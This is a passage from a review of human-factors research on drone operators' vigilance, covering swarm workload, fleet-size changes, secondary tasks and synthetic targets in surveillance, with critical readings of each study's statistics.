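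Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, on a scale from 0 to 100, from measures such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. They counted 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. Of 12,181 usable estimates across 12 shifts, 377, or about 3%, were in the overload range. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The commanders also completed their missions, so Adams and colleagues answered yes to the question in their title.

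A shift's average workload can hide a busy spell, as it did on 16 November. Visitors came to watch that day, so the team planned to launch every available vehicle at once and keep as many moving as possible. The commander sent out 103 different vehicles during the shift, though not all at the same time. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5% afterwards. The average for the whole shift was about 50, well within the normal range.

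The number of vehicles predicted workload poorly. On one rainy day indoors, the same commander averaged 45 on the workload scale with 80 simulated vehicles and 52, the highest average of any shift, with only 26. The commander's own ratings went the other way, at 28 out of 100 with 80 vehicles and 22 with 26, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either measure. The longest spell of overload came when network failures had kept the real vehicles on the ground and the commander was struggling to get orders through to 30 simulated ones. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to allocate vehicles and had to pick them individually.

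Adams and colleagues recorded no underload, and the lowest estimate was 28.7, but this is weak evidence that a large swarm prevents underload. They could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so they filled in the visual part of workload with an average from a model of a different task. A commander looking at nothing in particular would still have been given an average visual workload. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this correction affects the lowest scores most. In one shift, a commander had nothing to do while waiting for a colleague to launch the mission plan, yet the estimates stayed around 35, which counted as normal. Stress can also raise the estimates by increasing heart rate and breathing.

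Being busy did not prevent fatigue either. During each of two demanding shifts, one commander's fatigue ratings rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 in about two hours. The team was spending 13.5 hours a day on site, which may explain much of the increase. Adams and colleagues did not run comparison shifts with a small fleet or plant rare events to test whether the commanders were still paying attention.

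The result also applies poorly to watching a house. The robots searched for printed tags, which their software recognised automatically, and the commander did not have to study video. The developers had tried live feeds in earlier exercises but found them of little use because the image quality was poor and the connections were unreliable. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few feeds would add to the workload.

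The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that relayed orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a swarm team in the OFFSET programme with five human roles. In that team, the commander set the objectives and a separate operator turned them into orders for the swarm. An employer who used "one person, 100 robots" as a staffing ratio would therefore leave out most of the people needed.

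### Fleets of five to fifteen drones

More recent studies have looked at fleets closer to what a company might try first. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six experienced drone pilots a headset that displayed a miniature 3D model of a city. The pilots supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones on seven-minute building inspections and could take manual control of any drone. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilots about the state of the mission and the drones.

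| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Operators' awareness of the drones' condition fell most between 5 and 10 drones, even though output per drone hardly changed, so measuring output alone would have missed the decline. The later drop in output per drone, with 15 drones, is harder to interpret because the fleet may have been running out of places to inspect. At 32.1 points each, the 15 drones covered about 480 of the mission's 532 points.

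Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6, which they treat as an upper bound because real drones would have delays and degraded video. They consider 5 to 10 a more realistic range. The study had only six pilots, so these numbers are rough.

How the pilots used their attention may matter more here than the exact limit. With five drones, they intervened more by hand, and one described rerouting drones to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, they relied more on the automation and mostly reacted to problems. One pilot said it was easier to "just let it go" with the largest fleet. Extra drones therefore made the pilots busier but also more likely to wait for alerts, a change that workload ratings alone would not reveal. Designers worry about this same passive style of supervision in bored operators.

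Barr and colleagues also saw signs of strain in 20-minute search-and-rescue simulations with six drones. In a preliminary version, the drones' alerts and advice from an assistant program appeared in separate tabs. Participants felt pressed to answer the many alerts and often missed important advice. In missions without the assistant, operators who took longer to deal with a stuck drone typically found fewer people. The delay may have caused this, but slower operators may also have been less skilled in general.

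The assistant in Barr and colleagues' study suggested which action to take next and significantly improved performance. Similar tools could let one person manage more drones. In earlier research cited in the study, even experienced operators struggled with three drones in complex settings where each needed a lot of control, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Software that reduces the time each drone needs makes a larger fleet safer, but it also removes the work that was supposed to relieve the operator's boredom.

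### What happens when the fleet changes size

Adding vehicles during a quiet watch changes the size of the fleet mid-mission. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies of such changes, with 34 participants. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. After each clip, participants reported the missing drone's colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. Hunt and colleagues checked whether these answers depended on the number of drones in the previous clip.

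In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. The direction of the change barely affected accuracy, but it did affect workload ratings. After a small increase, people generally rated a swarm as no harder, and sometimes easier, than when they had just seen one of the same size. After a small decrease, they rated it as equally hard or harder. Hunt and colleagues conclude that gradually adding drones helps operators adjust, and that some workload lingers after a small reduction.

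In the second study, 18 other people saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the number of drones changed by up to 16 at a time. Changes of four produced a similar pattern in the workload ratings and no clear pattern in accuracy. With changes of eight, accuracy fell after every increase and improved after every decrease. This seemed to persist with changes of 12, but the differences in workload ratings shrank and then disappeared.

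Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would move the ratings further from the baseline. They found the reverse but still count the prediction as supported, arguing that a large change shocks the operator into a mental reset. Several participants described large jumps as stressful or surprising. But Hunt and colleagues came up with the reset explanation after the fact, and they report no significance tests, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

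The workload ratings could also have a simpler explanation. Someone who can barely tell 12 drones from 10 may just repeat their last rating, which would make the rating for 12 a little too low after a clip with 10, and the rating for 10 a little too high after a clip with 12. These errors would look like easing in and lingering workload even if neither existed. Repeating ratings would also explain why the pattern disappeared after large jumps in the number of drones, which people can easily see.

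The accuracy result is more useful to a designer because it suggests that giving an operator eight or more extra drones at once could immediately harm monitoring. Experiments on gradual and sudden changes in workload have tested this more broadly.

The clips provide almost no evidence about underload. The first study contained about 100 of them and the second about 75, or roughly 12 and 9 minutes of video. A drone vanished in every clip, so participants never had to keep watching while nothing happened. They did not control the drones either. Hunt and colleagues note that software could often flag a missing drone, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems. An operator three hours into a quiet watch might become more alert when given four more drones, or might keep daydreaming. Seven-second clips cannot show which would happen or how long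 any improvement would last.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have added vehicles to reduce boredom, though existing studies each include part of what such a test would need. Hart kept people underoccupied for four hours but gave each of them four vehicles. Crandall and Cummings varied the number of robots, and Xu and colleagues varied the number of drones, but their sessions lasted eight minutes or less. Adams and colleagues followed commanders for hours but had no small fleet for comparison.

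A proper test could repeat Hart's quiet four-hour mission with one, four and eight drones. Eight drones will film more people than one even if the operator's attention is no better, so researchers should keep the same drone over the same house in every condition and compare how often operators notice somebody at its door. If operators notice more of these people when they have eight drones, the extra vehicles have improved their attention. A larger fleet may still be worth having if they notice fewer, because it covers more houses, although operators would watch each house less well.

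Until somebody runs such a test, a designer can justify extra vehicles by the useful work they do, but not by claiming that they improve the operator's attention. The extra vehicle's task also matters. A drone mapping a field may need a new route every 20 minutes and can safely circle for a while if the operator is busy. It would provide regular work without taking the operator's eyes off the first drone for long, whereas a drone over a second house would need watching the whole time.

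## Adding a secondary task

A designer can control a secondary task much more closely than an extra drone. The task can be as short or as easy as the designer likes, and stopping it does not leave an aircraft unattended. Its purpose here is to reduce inattention rather than to measure spare capacity. In some tests, people missed far fewer targets when they had a secondary task. In others the task made no difference, and in a few it made people worse at watching.

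### Design choices and what the theories predict

A secondary task can be related to the mission or unrelated to it. Asking which drone has the least fuel makes the operator look back at the display and may reveal something useful, while a general-knowledge quiz does neither. The task can run continuously, like keeping a camera centred on a moving car, or come up every few minutes. The designer also has to decide which sense it uses, since an operator can listen to a question while watching video but has to look away to read one. The task can also require a lot of memory, such as putting a string of digits in a new order, or almost none.

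If underload causes the decrement, the most engaging tasks should help most, but if overload causes it, as Grier and colleagues argue, the most demanding tasks should do the most harm. Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory refines the overload prediction. Wickens proposed that people have partly separate pools of attention for different kinds of work, such as seeing and hearing, so a spoken question should harm a visual watch less than a written one would. The total amount of work still matters in his theory, so a hard enough spoken task could also do harm.

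*Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (Ariga and Lleras, 2011) proposed that people gradually lose hold of the goal of watching when they pursue it without interruption. Briefly switching to something else should renew the goal, even if the switch involves little work. In the experiment, people held digits in memory during a visual monitoring task. The performance of those who recalled the digits only at the end still declined steeply, so the extra memory load did not prevent the decline.

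Testing continuous secondary tasks should distinguish between these accounts. Such tasks stimulate the operator constantly, which should help one who is underloaded, but they give the operator few chances to return afresh to the main task and give an overloaded operator no chance to recover.

### Interruptions that followed a miss

In 2007, Mark St. John and Matthew Risser reported one of the most encouraging results. Participants watched for a truck icon that was slightly larger than the others. An icon appeared for 0.4 seconds every two seconds in one of six fixed places, and about three a minute were targets. Each person did the 45-minute watch twice, once without interruptions and once with software that interrupted them whenever they missed a target. Each participant received one of three kinds of interruption. One was a ring tone that required no thought, and the other two were spoken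 strings of three or four digits that the participant had to reorder.

*A real-time closed-loop system for predicting and counteracting lapses of attention* (Kobus, St. John and Risser, 2008) reports that all three interruptions reduced misses by about 30%. The researchers had expected the digit tasks to help more than the ring tone because the tasks were more demanding and engaging, but they did not. They still take the result as support for their theory that a task can rouse people without using up the attention they need for watching. The result does show that moderately hard mental work need not harm a visual watch overall. But the ring tone added almost no work, so the experiment gives no reason to think the extra load caused the benefit.

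The interruptions may also have worked as feedback, since they came after missed targets and participants could have worked out that each one meant a mistake and tried harder. Periodic performance feedback alone reduced the decrement in the 18-minute experiment. A drone system could not usefully copy this arrangement, because software that could detect that the operator had missed a man at the door could simply report the man. St. John and Risser used missed targets as a stand-in for physiological signs of inattention, which a real system might detect before a miss.

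Participants whose performance declined most without interruptions improved most with them. Kobus and colleagues interpret this as interruptions helping more vulnerable people more. Some of that improvement would probably have happened even if the interruptions did nothing, because people who had an unusually bad session without interruptions would tend to do better in their other session.

The digit tasks also had a drawback, because participants were worse at detecting targets that appeared while they were reordering digits. But they found the ring tone more frustrating and less appropriate than the digits. A designer might prefer the ring tone because it leaves the operator free to watch, but operators might resent it or turn it off.

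### No benefit on video feeds

*Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011) tested the same idea on a task closer to drone surveillance. Its 16 participants, all staff at a US Air Force base, monitored two simulated video feeds of street intersections for suspicious behaviour. Each participant did one 45-minute session without interruptions and another interrupted by either an alarm or a mental task. The interruptions followed a partly random schedule, which would have made the method much simpler to use because nobody would need to monitor the operator's physiology.

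| | St. John and Risser | French and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One slightly larger icon | 11 kinds of suspicious behaviour |
| Where targets appeared | Six fixed places | Anywhere in two video feeds |
| Targets per minute | 3 | 0.4 |
| Time each target was visible | 0.4 seconds | 11 seconds (median) |
| When interruptions came | After a missed target | On a partly random schedule |
| Change in misses | About 30% fewer | No significant change |

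The interruptions did not appear to tire participants or make them more alert. Hits fell between the first and second 15 minutes and then partly recovered, with or without interruptions. Overall workload ratings were similar, at about 34 out of 100 without interruptions and 32 with them. Participants reported lower engagement after both sessions than at the start of the experiment.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Only about eight people received each kind of interruption, and each session contained about 18 targets. If people normally missed a quarter of the targets, 30% fewer misses would lower the average from 4.5 to about 3.2. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 30 people for each kind of interruption, even if chance were the only source of variation in their scores.

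French and colleagues suspected that the random schedule, the more realistic task or both explained the different result. Their experiment cannot show which, because it changed the schedule and the task at the same time. They concluded that physiological monitoring might be necessary.

In a follow-up, *Combating Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, Carretta and French (2012) timed a mental task to match more closely the pattern that physiological triggering had originally produced. Performance declined during the watch, and the mental task again did not affect it. Carretta and French doubt that the method is robust enough for real work, especially when nothing links the interruptions to the operator's attention. Copying a triggered pattern does not provide that link, since the task may arrive when the operator is already alert. The two failures are therefore evidence against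 interruptions on a fixed or random timetable, but provide little evidence about interruptions that arrive during a lapse.

### A tracking task for soldiers

The US Army tested a much more demanding secondary task in a drone simulator. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) recruited 22 soldiers, not specifically drone operators. The soldiers watched a map on a tablet, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. In each of two four-hour sessions, held on separate days, they worked for two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19, with a 15-minute break in between. Half of the comparison therefore tests the effect of increasing the main task, though the second day also tested a secondary task.

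On the first day, accuracy at the low event rate averaged about 92% in the first 15 minutes and 88% in the next 15, then stayed at roughly 80%. At the high rate, it averaged about 91% over the two hours. Soldiers found the high rate more work, rating their workload at 47 out of 100, against 40 at the low rate. Operators seem to do better when they are busier, since soldiers with nearly five times as many events made a smaller proportion of errors.

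The statistics are less convincing. When Kelley and colleagues analysed both event rates together, they found no significant effects on accuracy. They then analysed the rates separately and found a decline at the low rate (p = 0.05) but not at the high rate. A significant result at one rate and a non-significant result at the other do not show that the rates differ in their effect. On the second day, accuracy also declined significantly at the high rate, so a busy map did not reliably prevent the decrement.

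The reported response times need correcting. Kelley and colleagues write that soldiers responded more slowly at the low event rate, but the means they give, 1,051 milliseconds at the low rate and 1,449 at the high rate, show the opposite. Their discussion repeats that responses were quicker at the high rate, so they probably transposed the two means. The 1,449 figure also has the larger standard error, which fits that explanation because averages based on fewer events should vary more. However, the report gives identical test statistics for the effects of time and event rate, even though tests of eight time blocks and two event rates should have different degrees of freedom. The slowing at the low rate is therefore likely but not certain.

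On the second day, Kelley and colleagues assigned soldiers to a control group, a group that received bright blue-green light or a group with a secondary task. The secondary task was to steer the drone's camera by hand to keep it continuously on a target while also watching the map. COVID-19 delays had reduced recruitment, and technical faults made two soldiers' data unusable, leaving groups of five, five and ten.

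At the low event rate, the change in accuracy over time differed significantly among the three groups, but none of the 24 follow-up comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. The tracking group's accuracy seemed to decline steadily, like the control group's, and then improve in the last 15 minutes. At the high rate, the groups showed no sign of differing. Kelley and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, which is fair with so few people.

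The late improvement might have nothing to do with tracking, since the students in Wohleber et al.'s study also improved near the end of a simulated mission. Nor could a designer have learned much about secondary tasks in general from a clear failure, because steering a camera is continuous and uses the eyes, so multiple resource theory would predict strong competition with watching a map. But steering a camera is a realistic part of surveillance work, so a larger test is worthwhile.

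A sound prompted every soldier, including those in the control group, to rate their workload every two minutes, but accuracy at the low rate still fell. The soldiers tended to give the same rating throughout a session, perhaps because they had stopped thinking about it. A light secondary task, such as answering an occasional prompt, may do little to maintain attention once people can do it automatically.

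### Eight questions in 45 minutes

The best evidence for a light secondary task comes from simulated driving. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen (2023) showed 117 students a 45-minute video from inside a partly automated car. A vehicle passed in the opposite lane about every two seconds, and participants had to press the spacebar when one crossed the centre line, as 68 of the 1,350 vehicles did. One group did only this task. A second group also answered eight simple general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third group instead answered eight questions about the drive, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles an hour, while doing the same spacebar task. A recorded voice asked the questions at irregular intervals, and participants answered yes or no aloud.

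| | No questions | General knowledge | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 94.5% | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Sensitivity (A′, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.978 |
| Response criterion (B″, higher is stricter) | 0.075 | −0.025 | 0.069 |

The general-knowledge questions reduced the average number of missed hazards from about 3.7 to 1.4 per person. Detection in that group declined a little at first and then held steady, while it kept falling in the other two groups. Participants who answered general-knowledge questions were also more willing to report a hazard, but they did not respond any faster, and everyone slowed down as the drive went on. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

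Mishler and Chen argue that neither theory alone can explain these results. If any extra task harmed an overloaded watcher, the general-knowledge questions should have made detection worse. If watchers only needed more engagement, the driving questions should have helped at least as much as the general-knowledge ones. Mishler and Chen propose that both kinds of question re-engaged participants, but that the driving questions also competed for visual attention, which cancelled the benefit.

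This explanation is possible but hard to reconcile with how little visual work the task required. Participants answered only eight driving questions, and none coincided with a hazard. For the visual work to cancel the benefit, its effect would have to last well beyond the glance at a road sign. The signs were also on the right side of the road, while the hazards came from the opposite lane, so the driving questions drew people's eyes away from the place they were supposed to monitor. A question about the opposite lane might have worked better, so the result does not show that mission-related questions are useless.

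The eight questions added very little work. If each took five seconds, together they would have raised utilisation by about 1.5 percentage points. A benefit from so little work fits Ariga and Lleras's idea of a brief switch better than the idea that operators need a heavier load. Mishler and Chen describe the questions as short breaks that may interrupt daydreaming.

Hazard detection was already close to perfect, which limits what can be concluded about harder watches. False alarms were also rare, and Mishler and Chen warn that this makes the sensitivity and criterion figures uncertain. Like St. John and Risser's icons, the passing cars gave participants something to judge every two seconds. A drone operator watching an unchanging house has no such regular judgments to make, and after three hours may be irritated by a question about January.

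### Talking while steering

In a 2011 simulator study, Paul Atchley and Mark Chan gave drivers who steered by hand either no verbal task, a continuous one, or one that began late in a monotonous drive. Drivers kept to their lane better when they had a verbal task at the point where vigilance was lowest. The drive lasted only about 25 minutes, so the researchers could not tell whether talking would also help people who were more tired.

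*A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness* (Atchley, Chan and Gregersen, 2014) extended the drive to 90 minutes. In the verbal task, drivers heard a word every four seconds and replied with the first word that came to mind, which needed little memory. The late group did this only in about the last tenth of the drive. The "continuous" group did it throughout the first block and then for two minutes in each of the eight later blocks. A third group listened to a radio show, and a fourth had no added task.

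The late group's lane position became much steadier when the talking started, with its standard deviation falling from 0.51 to 0.38 metres. In the final block, the standard deviation was 0.49 metres in the continuous group, 0.46 with the radio show and 0.55 with no added task. Electrical recordings from the scalp also suggested that the late group became more alert, while the other groups did not change significantly.

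Steady steering may be a misleading measure of attention. The continuous group also kept to the lane better early in the drive, but without a matching change in the scalp recordings. Atchley and colleagues suggest that talking may have distracted these drivers from small movements of the car, so they made fewer unnecessary corrections. They think greater alertness more likely explains the late group's steering, because that group's recordings changed along with it.

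The results for memory of the roadside were less favourable. Drivers in the continuous group later recalled 34% of the billboards they had passed, compared with 64% in the group without a task. The late group also recalled 64%, but those drivers had passed most of the billboards before they began to talk, so this does not prove that late talking was harmless.

Atchley and colleagues excluded 29 of their 69 drivers because of equipment failure or unusable recordings, which left only ten in each group. The talking that helped was new to the drivers and lasted about ten minutes, and the study does not show whether it would have kept helping for another hour. Atchley and colleagues suggest that a secondary task stops helping when it loses its novelty, which would be a serious limitation for an operator who hears the same kind of question on every shift.

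The same verbal task gave worse results when people were watching rather than steering. In *Benefits and Cost of Dual-Tasking in a Vigilance Task* (Chan, 2008), 120 students pressed a key for every digit except 3 over about 21 minutes. In the last block, students without a verbal task missed about 13 of the 200 digits that needed a response, while those who had just started the verbal task missed about 25. Students who had done the verbal task from the beginning improved with practice, but only to roughly the level of those without it.

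In a second experiment, Chan asked 60 students to press a key when they saw a rare shape instead. They missed so few of the shapes that the test could hardly have revealed a benefit. Starting to talk late in the task did not speed up their responses. Chan concluded that the benefits of a secondary task may not outweigh its drawbacks.

Chan's thesis also describes a 25-minute drive with the same three verbal conditions as the 2011 paper, and the two may be the same experiment. Before a gust of wind late in the drive, the late talkers' lane position varied less than that of the other groups. But the tables probably contain a copying error, because for each of the other groups, the means and standard deviations before the late gust are identical to those before the first. These figures therefore cannot show how steadily the other groups were driving late in the session.

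### Memory load and the case for rest

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested whether people recover because they change tasks or because they stop working. In the study, 521 students watched small ovals flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when one was 25 millimetres from the centre rather than 20. After about three and a half minutes, each student spent 1 minute and 46 seconds on one of five activities, then watched ovals again.

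| Activity during the interruption | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Resting, with a countdown | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | 4 ms slower |
| Spotting a rare letter | +0.004 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 | 18 ms slower |
| Continuing to watch ovals | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

Rest was the only activity after which people both detected targets significantly better and responded significantly faster. The other activities ranked roughly as Helton and Russell had predicted from how much each overlapped with watching ovals. Remembering letters, which needed neither spatial memory nor sustained watching, did the least harm. They regard the results as evidence for resource depletion, since a rest with a countdown seems unlikely to be more stimulating than a memory game.

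The results also support changing tasks, because every alternative left people better off than continuing without a pause. Both resource theory and Ariga and Lleras's account predict this. Helton and Russell had disputed Ariga and Lleras's account in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (2012). The 2015 experiment does not settle the dispute, although the advantage of rest over other changes of task is harder to explain by switching alone.

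The interruptions in this experiment replaced the watch, but an operator with a secondary task usually has to keep watching at the same time, which is harder. In studies from 2011 and 2013, Helton and Russell gave people something to remember during a watch, and the decrement became worse whether the memory task was verbal or spatial. Spatial memory tasks interfered further with a spatial watch, even when people did not do both at once. An earlier study by Caggiano and Parasuraman had found a decrement with a spatial memory load but not with a verbal one. The results suggest that spatial memory tasks are a poor choice for drone operators, but they conflict on whether verbal ones are safe.

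The sessions lasted about seven minutes, with 50 ovals to judge every minute. A drone watch is far slower, so depletion may matter less and boredom more. The pilot could watch the feed during a two-minute rest, so a full handover might not be needed.

### Questions and clicks in air traffic control

Air traffic researchers have tried secondary tasks that are part of the job. Mishler and Chen cite a 2012 study by Pop and colleagues in which people monitored a simulated automated airspace and clicked on each aircraft as it entered. Mishler and Chen write that clicking removed the vigilance decrement, but only after extended practice. The 16 participants were undergraduates who had trained on the simulator for six weeks before four weeks of monitoring.

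That qualification could make the method more or less useful for drone operators. Professional operators have much more practice than most laboratory participants, so short experiments may underestimate how much a routine action would help them. But the students had regular occasions to click as aircraft entered, while an operator watching a quiet house may have none. Inventing something to click on would amount to adding a synthetic event.

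Kim and Borst (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, used questions instead. A panel beside the radar screen displayed a yes-or-no question about the traffic and a bar counting down the time left to answer. The panel also showed a count of correct and incorrect answers to motivate the controller. The questions reduced the peaks in workload when the automation failed, but controllers were no better at handling the traffic manually afterwards.

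A lower peak in workload is useful if it leaves a controller able to deal with another problem, but it does not show that the controller noticed the failure sooner or made a better decision. The questions were also on a separate panel, so controllers had to look away from the traffic to read them. A drone designer could instead use spoken questions about something the operator should be watching, such as how many people are in the yard. Nobody appears to have compared this with Kim and Borst's panel.

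### What separates the successes from the failures

Mishler and Chen offer the clearest answer on which secondary tasks help. In their review of earlier studies, helpful tasks were mostly infrequent and did not overlap with the main task, while harmful ones tended to be continuous, use working memory and overlap with it. Helpful tasks included general-knowledge quizzes for drivers and a brief voice task every 15 minutes for people in a truck simulator. As evidence of harm, they cite a meta-analysis in which drivers who used phones were worse at detecting hazards and had more collisions.

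The pattern is plausible, but almost every feature of it has exceptions. French and colleagues' interruptions were occasional and still did not help. St. John and Risser's digit tasks used working memory and reduced misses as much as a ring tone did. Clicking on aircraft is a visual task related to the job, but it helped after enough practice. Atchley and colleagues describe the truck-simulator task as reading out the odometer, which is also visual and related to driving. It is therefore hard to attribute the failure of Mishler and Chen's driving questions to their relevance or to the use of the eyes.

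Timing also doesn't fully explain why only some interruptions helped. St. John and Risser's interruptions followed missed targets, while the two Air Force studies that used a timetable found no benefit. But Mishler and Chen asked their questions at random times, and those still helped. Interruptions may work better when they are tied to the operator's attention, but that link may not be essential.

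The main task may matter more than any of these features. Detection clearly improved when people judged a simple object every two seconds, but tests using video with varied, infrequent targets found no clear improvement. Drone surveillance is much more like the video tests, so the benefit may not carry over to drone operators, although those tests were small enough to have missed a real benefit.

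Overlap with targets is the feature with the most direct evidence, because St. John and Risser observed the interference. It is also the hardest to avoid outside a laboratory, because nobody knows when a target will appear, such as a man leaving a house. Mishler and Chen knew when each hazard would appear and kept their questions away from it, so their result shows the benefit of questions without this interference.

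As a rough estimate, if a question occupied the operator for ten seconds every five minutes, and each person at the door were visible for 11 seconds, like the targets in French and colleagues' videos, about 7% of these people would be visible during at least part of a question. If the operator missed half of that 7% as a result, detection would fall by about 3.5 percentage points, as much as the gain that Mishler and Chen measured. With a question every 15 minutes, the loss would be about 1.2 points, but the benefit might shrink too.

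The pattern is therefore tentative. No experiment has separately varied the secondary task's relevance, frequency, sense and memory load on the same watch, and few have lasted as long as a drone shift. The most useful next test would show the same surveillance video to people who receive either no interruption, a tone, general-knowledge questions or questions about the scene. The tone would show whether answering questions has any effect beyond that of being interrupted. Researchers should have some targets appear during questions and count those separately.

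A designer who has to choose before then should start with short spoken questions that need little memory, ask them several minutes apart, and let the operator ignore them without penalty. The software should hold back a question whenever it has flagged something for the operator to look at. Varied questions are probably better than a fixed set, since the soldiers in Kelley and colleagues' study answered their workload prompts so automatically. Continuous tracking and spatial puzzles are poor first choices because, for as long as they last, they compete with the view of the house for the operator's attention.

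## Inserting synthetic targets and fictional traffic

Synthetic targets add work that the operator can do only by watching the feed, whereas even a spoken secondary task gives him something else to do. Software might draw an artificial man with a rifle into the video every ten minutes or so, then reveal that he was artificial once the operator reports him. Many airports already do this with weapons in X-ray images of bags, and researchers have tried a version of it in sonar. There is good evidence that people then report more of the real targets. They often report more harmless things too, which on a drone feed could mean real people who are unarmed.

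### Why people miss rare targets

In the best-known demonstration of the problem, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the prevalence of targets in a search task from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30% (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Wolfe later proposed that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and demand more evidence before reporting one. Giving up early matters a great deal in airport screening, where screeners often spend only about six seconds on a bag (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). A drone operator can also stop searching early, by looking away from the screen rather than moving on to the next bag.

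Demanding more evidence for a rare target is reasonable. Suppose 2% of the people who appear in a drone's video are armed, and a miss costs as much as a false alarm. An ideal observer would then report a weapon only when the person is more likely to be armed than not. Before the observer looks, the odds that a person is armed are p/(1−p), where p is the prevalence. Evidence at position x, measured from midway between the averages for armed and unarmed people, multiplies those odds by e^(d′x). The odds become even, and the observer should start reporting, at

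c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. With d′ = 2 and p = 2%, c is ln(49)/2, or 1.95, so the ideal observer reports only 17% of the armed people.

| Prevalence the observer expects | Criterion c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
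| 2% | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.45 | 0.7% | less than 0.001% |

Sensitivity is the same in every row. If synthetic targets raise the apparent prevalence from 2% to 20%, hits rise from 17% to 62% only because the observer is readier to report. Out of 1,000 real people, 20 of them armed, the observer would report about 12 armed people, up from about 3, but also 44 unarmed people, up from one or two. Total mistakes would rise from about 18 to 52. If a miss and a false alarm really were equally bad, synthetic targets would make this observer's performance worse, so the case for them depends on misses being much worse than false alarms.

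People adjust in the direction the formula gives, but not as far. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), 141 people found 58% of targets at 50% prevalence and 40% at 10% prevalence, while their false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%. Calculated from those averages, c rose from about 0.93 to 1.45, a little over half the increase the formula gives. Sensitivity hardly changed, going from 2.3 to 2.4. If drone operators behave similarly, synthetic targets would raise both hits and false alarms by less than the table suggests.

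The broader literature supports the same explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, observers' criteria were 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift may be somewhat overestimated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Few of the studies tested prevalence below 1%, and an armed man at a watched house may be far rarer than that.

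The shift was larger in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people quickly learn not to expect anything. Caruso and colleagues cite a road-hazard study in which the prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. Drone operators seldom find out what they missed, so they may have less of this bias for synthetic targets to correct.

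### Expectation, feedback and practice

A synthetic target changes what the operator expects, and it also allows feedback, because the software records where it places the target and can show the operator whether they spotted it. Each target also gives the operator practice at recognising a rifle in grainy video. It matters which of these effects helps, because a designer could provide practice, and perhaps some feedback, without putting anything false on a live feed.

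Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried to separate the effects of expectation and feedback. In their first experiment, 102 students searched displays of 12 letters for a T among Ls. The 250 ordinary displays gave no feedback, and only 10% contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback improved detection in the ordinary ones. Detection improved about as much when the added displays all contained a T and were scattered through the session as when half contained a T and came in one block. A final experiment indicated that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

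False alarms did not rise, and Becker and colleagues conclude that the students became better at telling targets from non-targets. That would be a benefit beyond the one in the formula, but false alarms were too rare to test this well. In a later experiment with 32 students, for example, hits rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. If a looser criterion had caused the whole improvement, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have risen only to about 1.8%, or one extra false alarm per student in 120 displays.

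Eye tracking in that experiment provides better evidence of a real improvement. With the extra displays, students looked first at items resembling the target they had been shown most often, although they did not inspect more items. They never looked at the target in 12.5% of the displays that contained one, compared with 17.8% without the extra displays.

This guidance helps people find only the kinds of target they see often. When students searched for both a T and an O, and the extra displays contained only one of them, the students got no better at detecting the other. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier found that a water bottle in 44% of baggage images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1% of them, though frequent tools did help people find a rare tool. A drone operator who sees many artificial riflemen may therefore get no better at noticing somebody burying a bomb.

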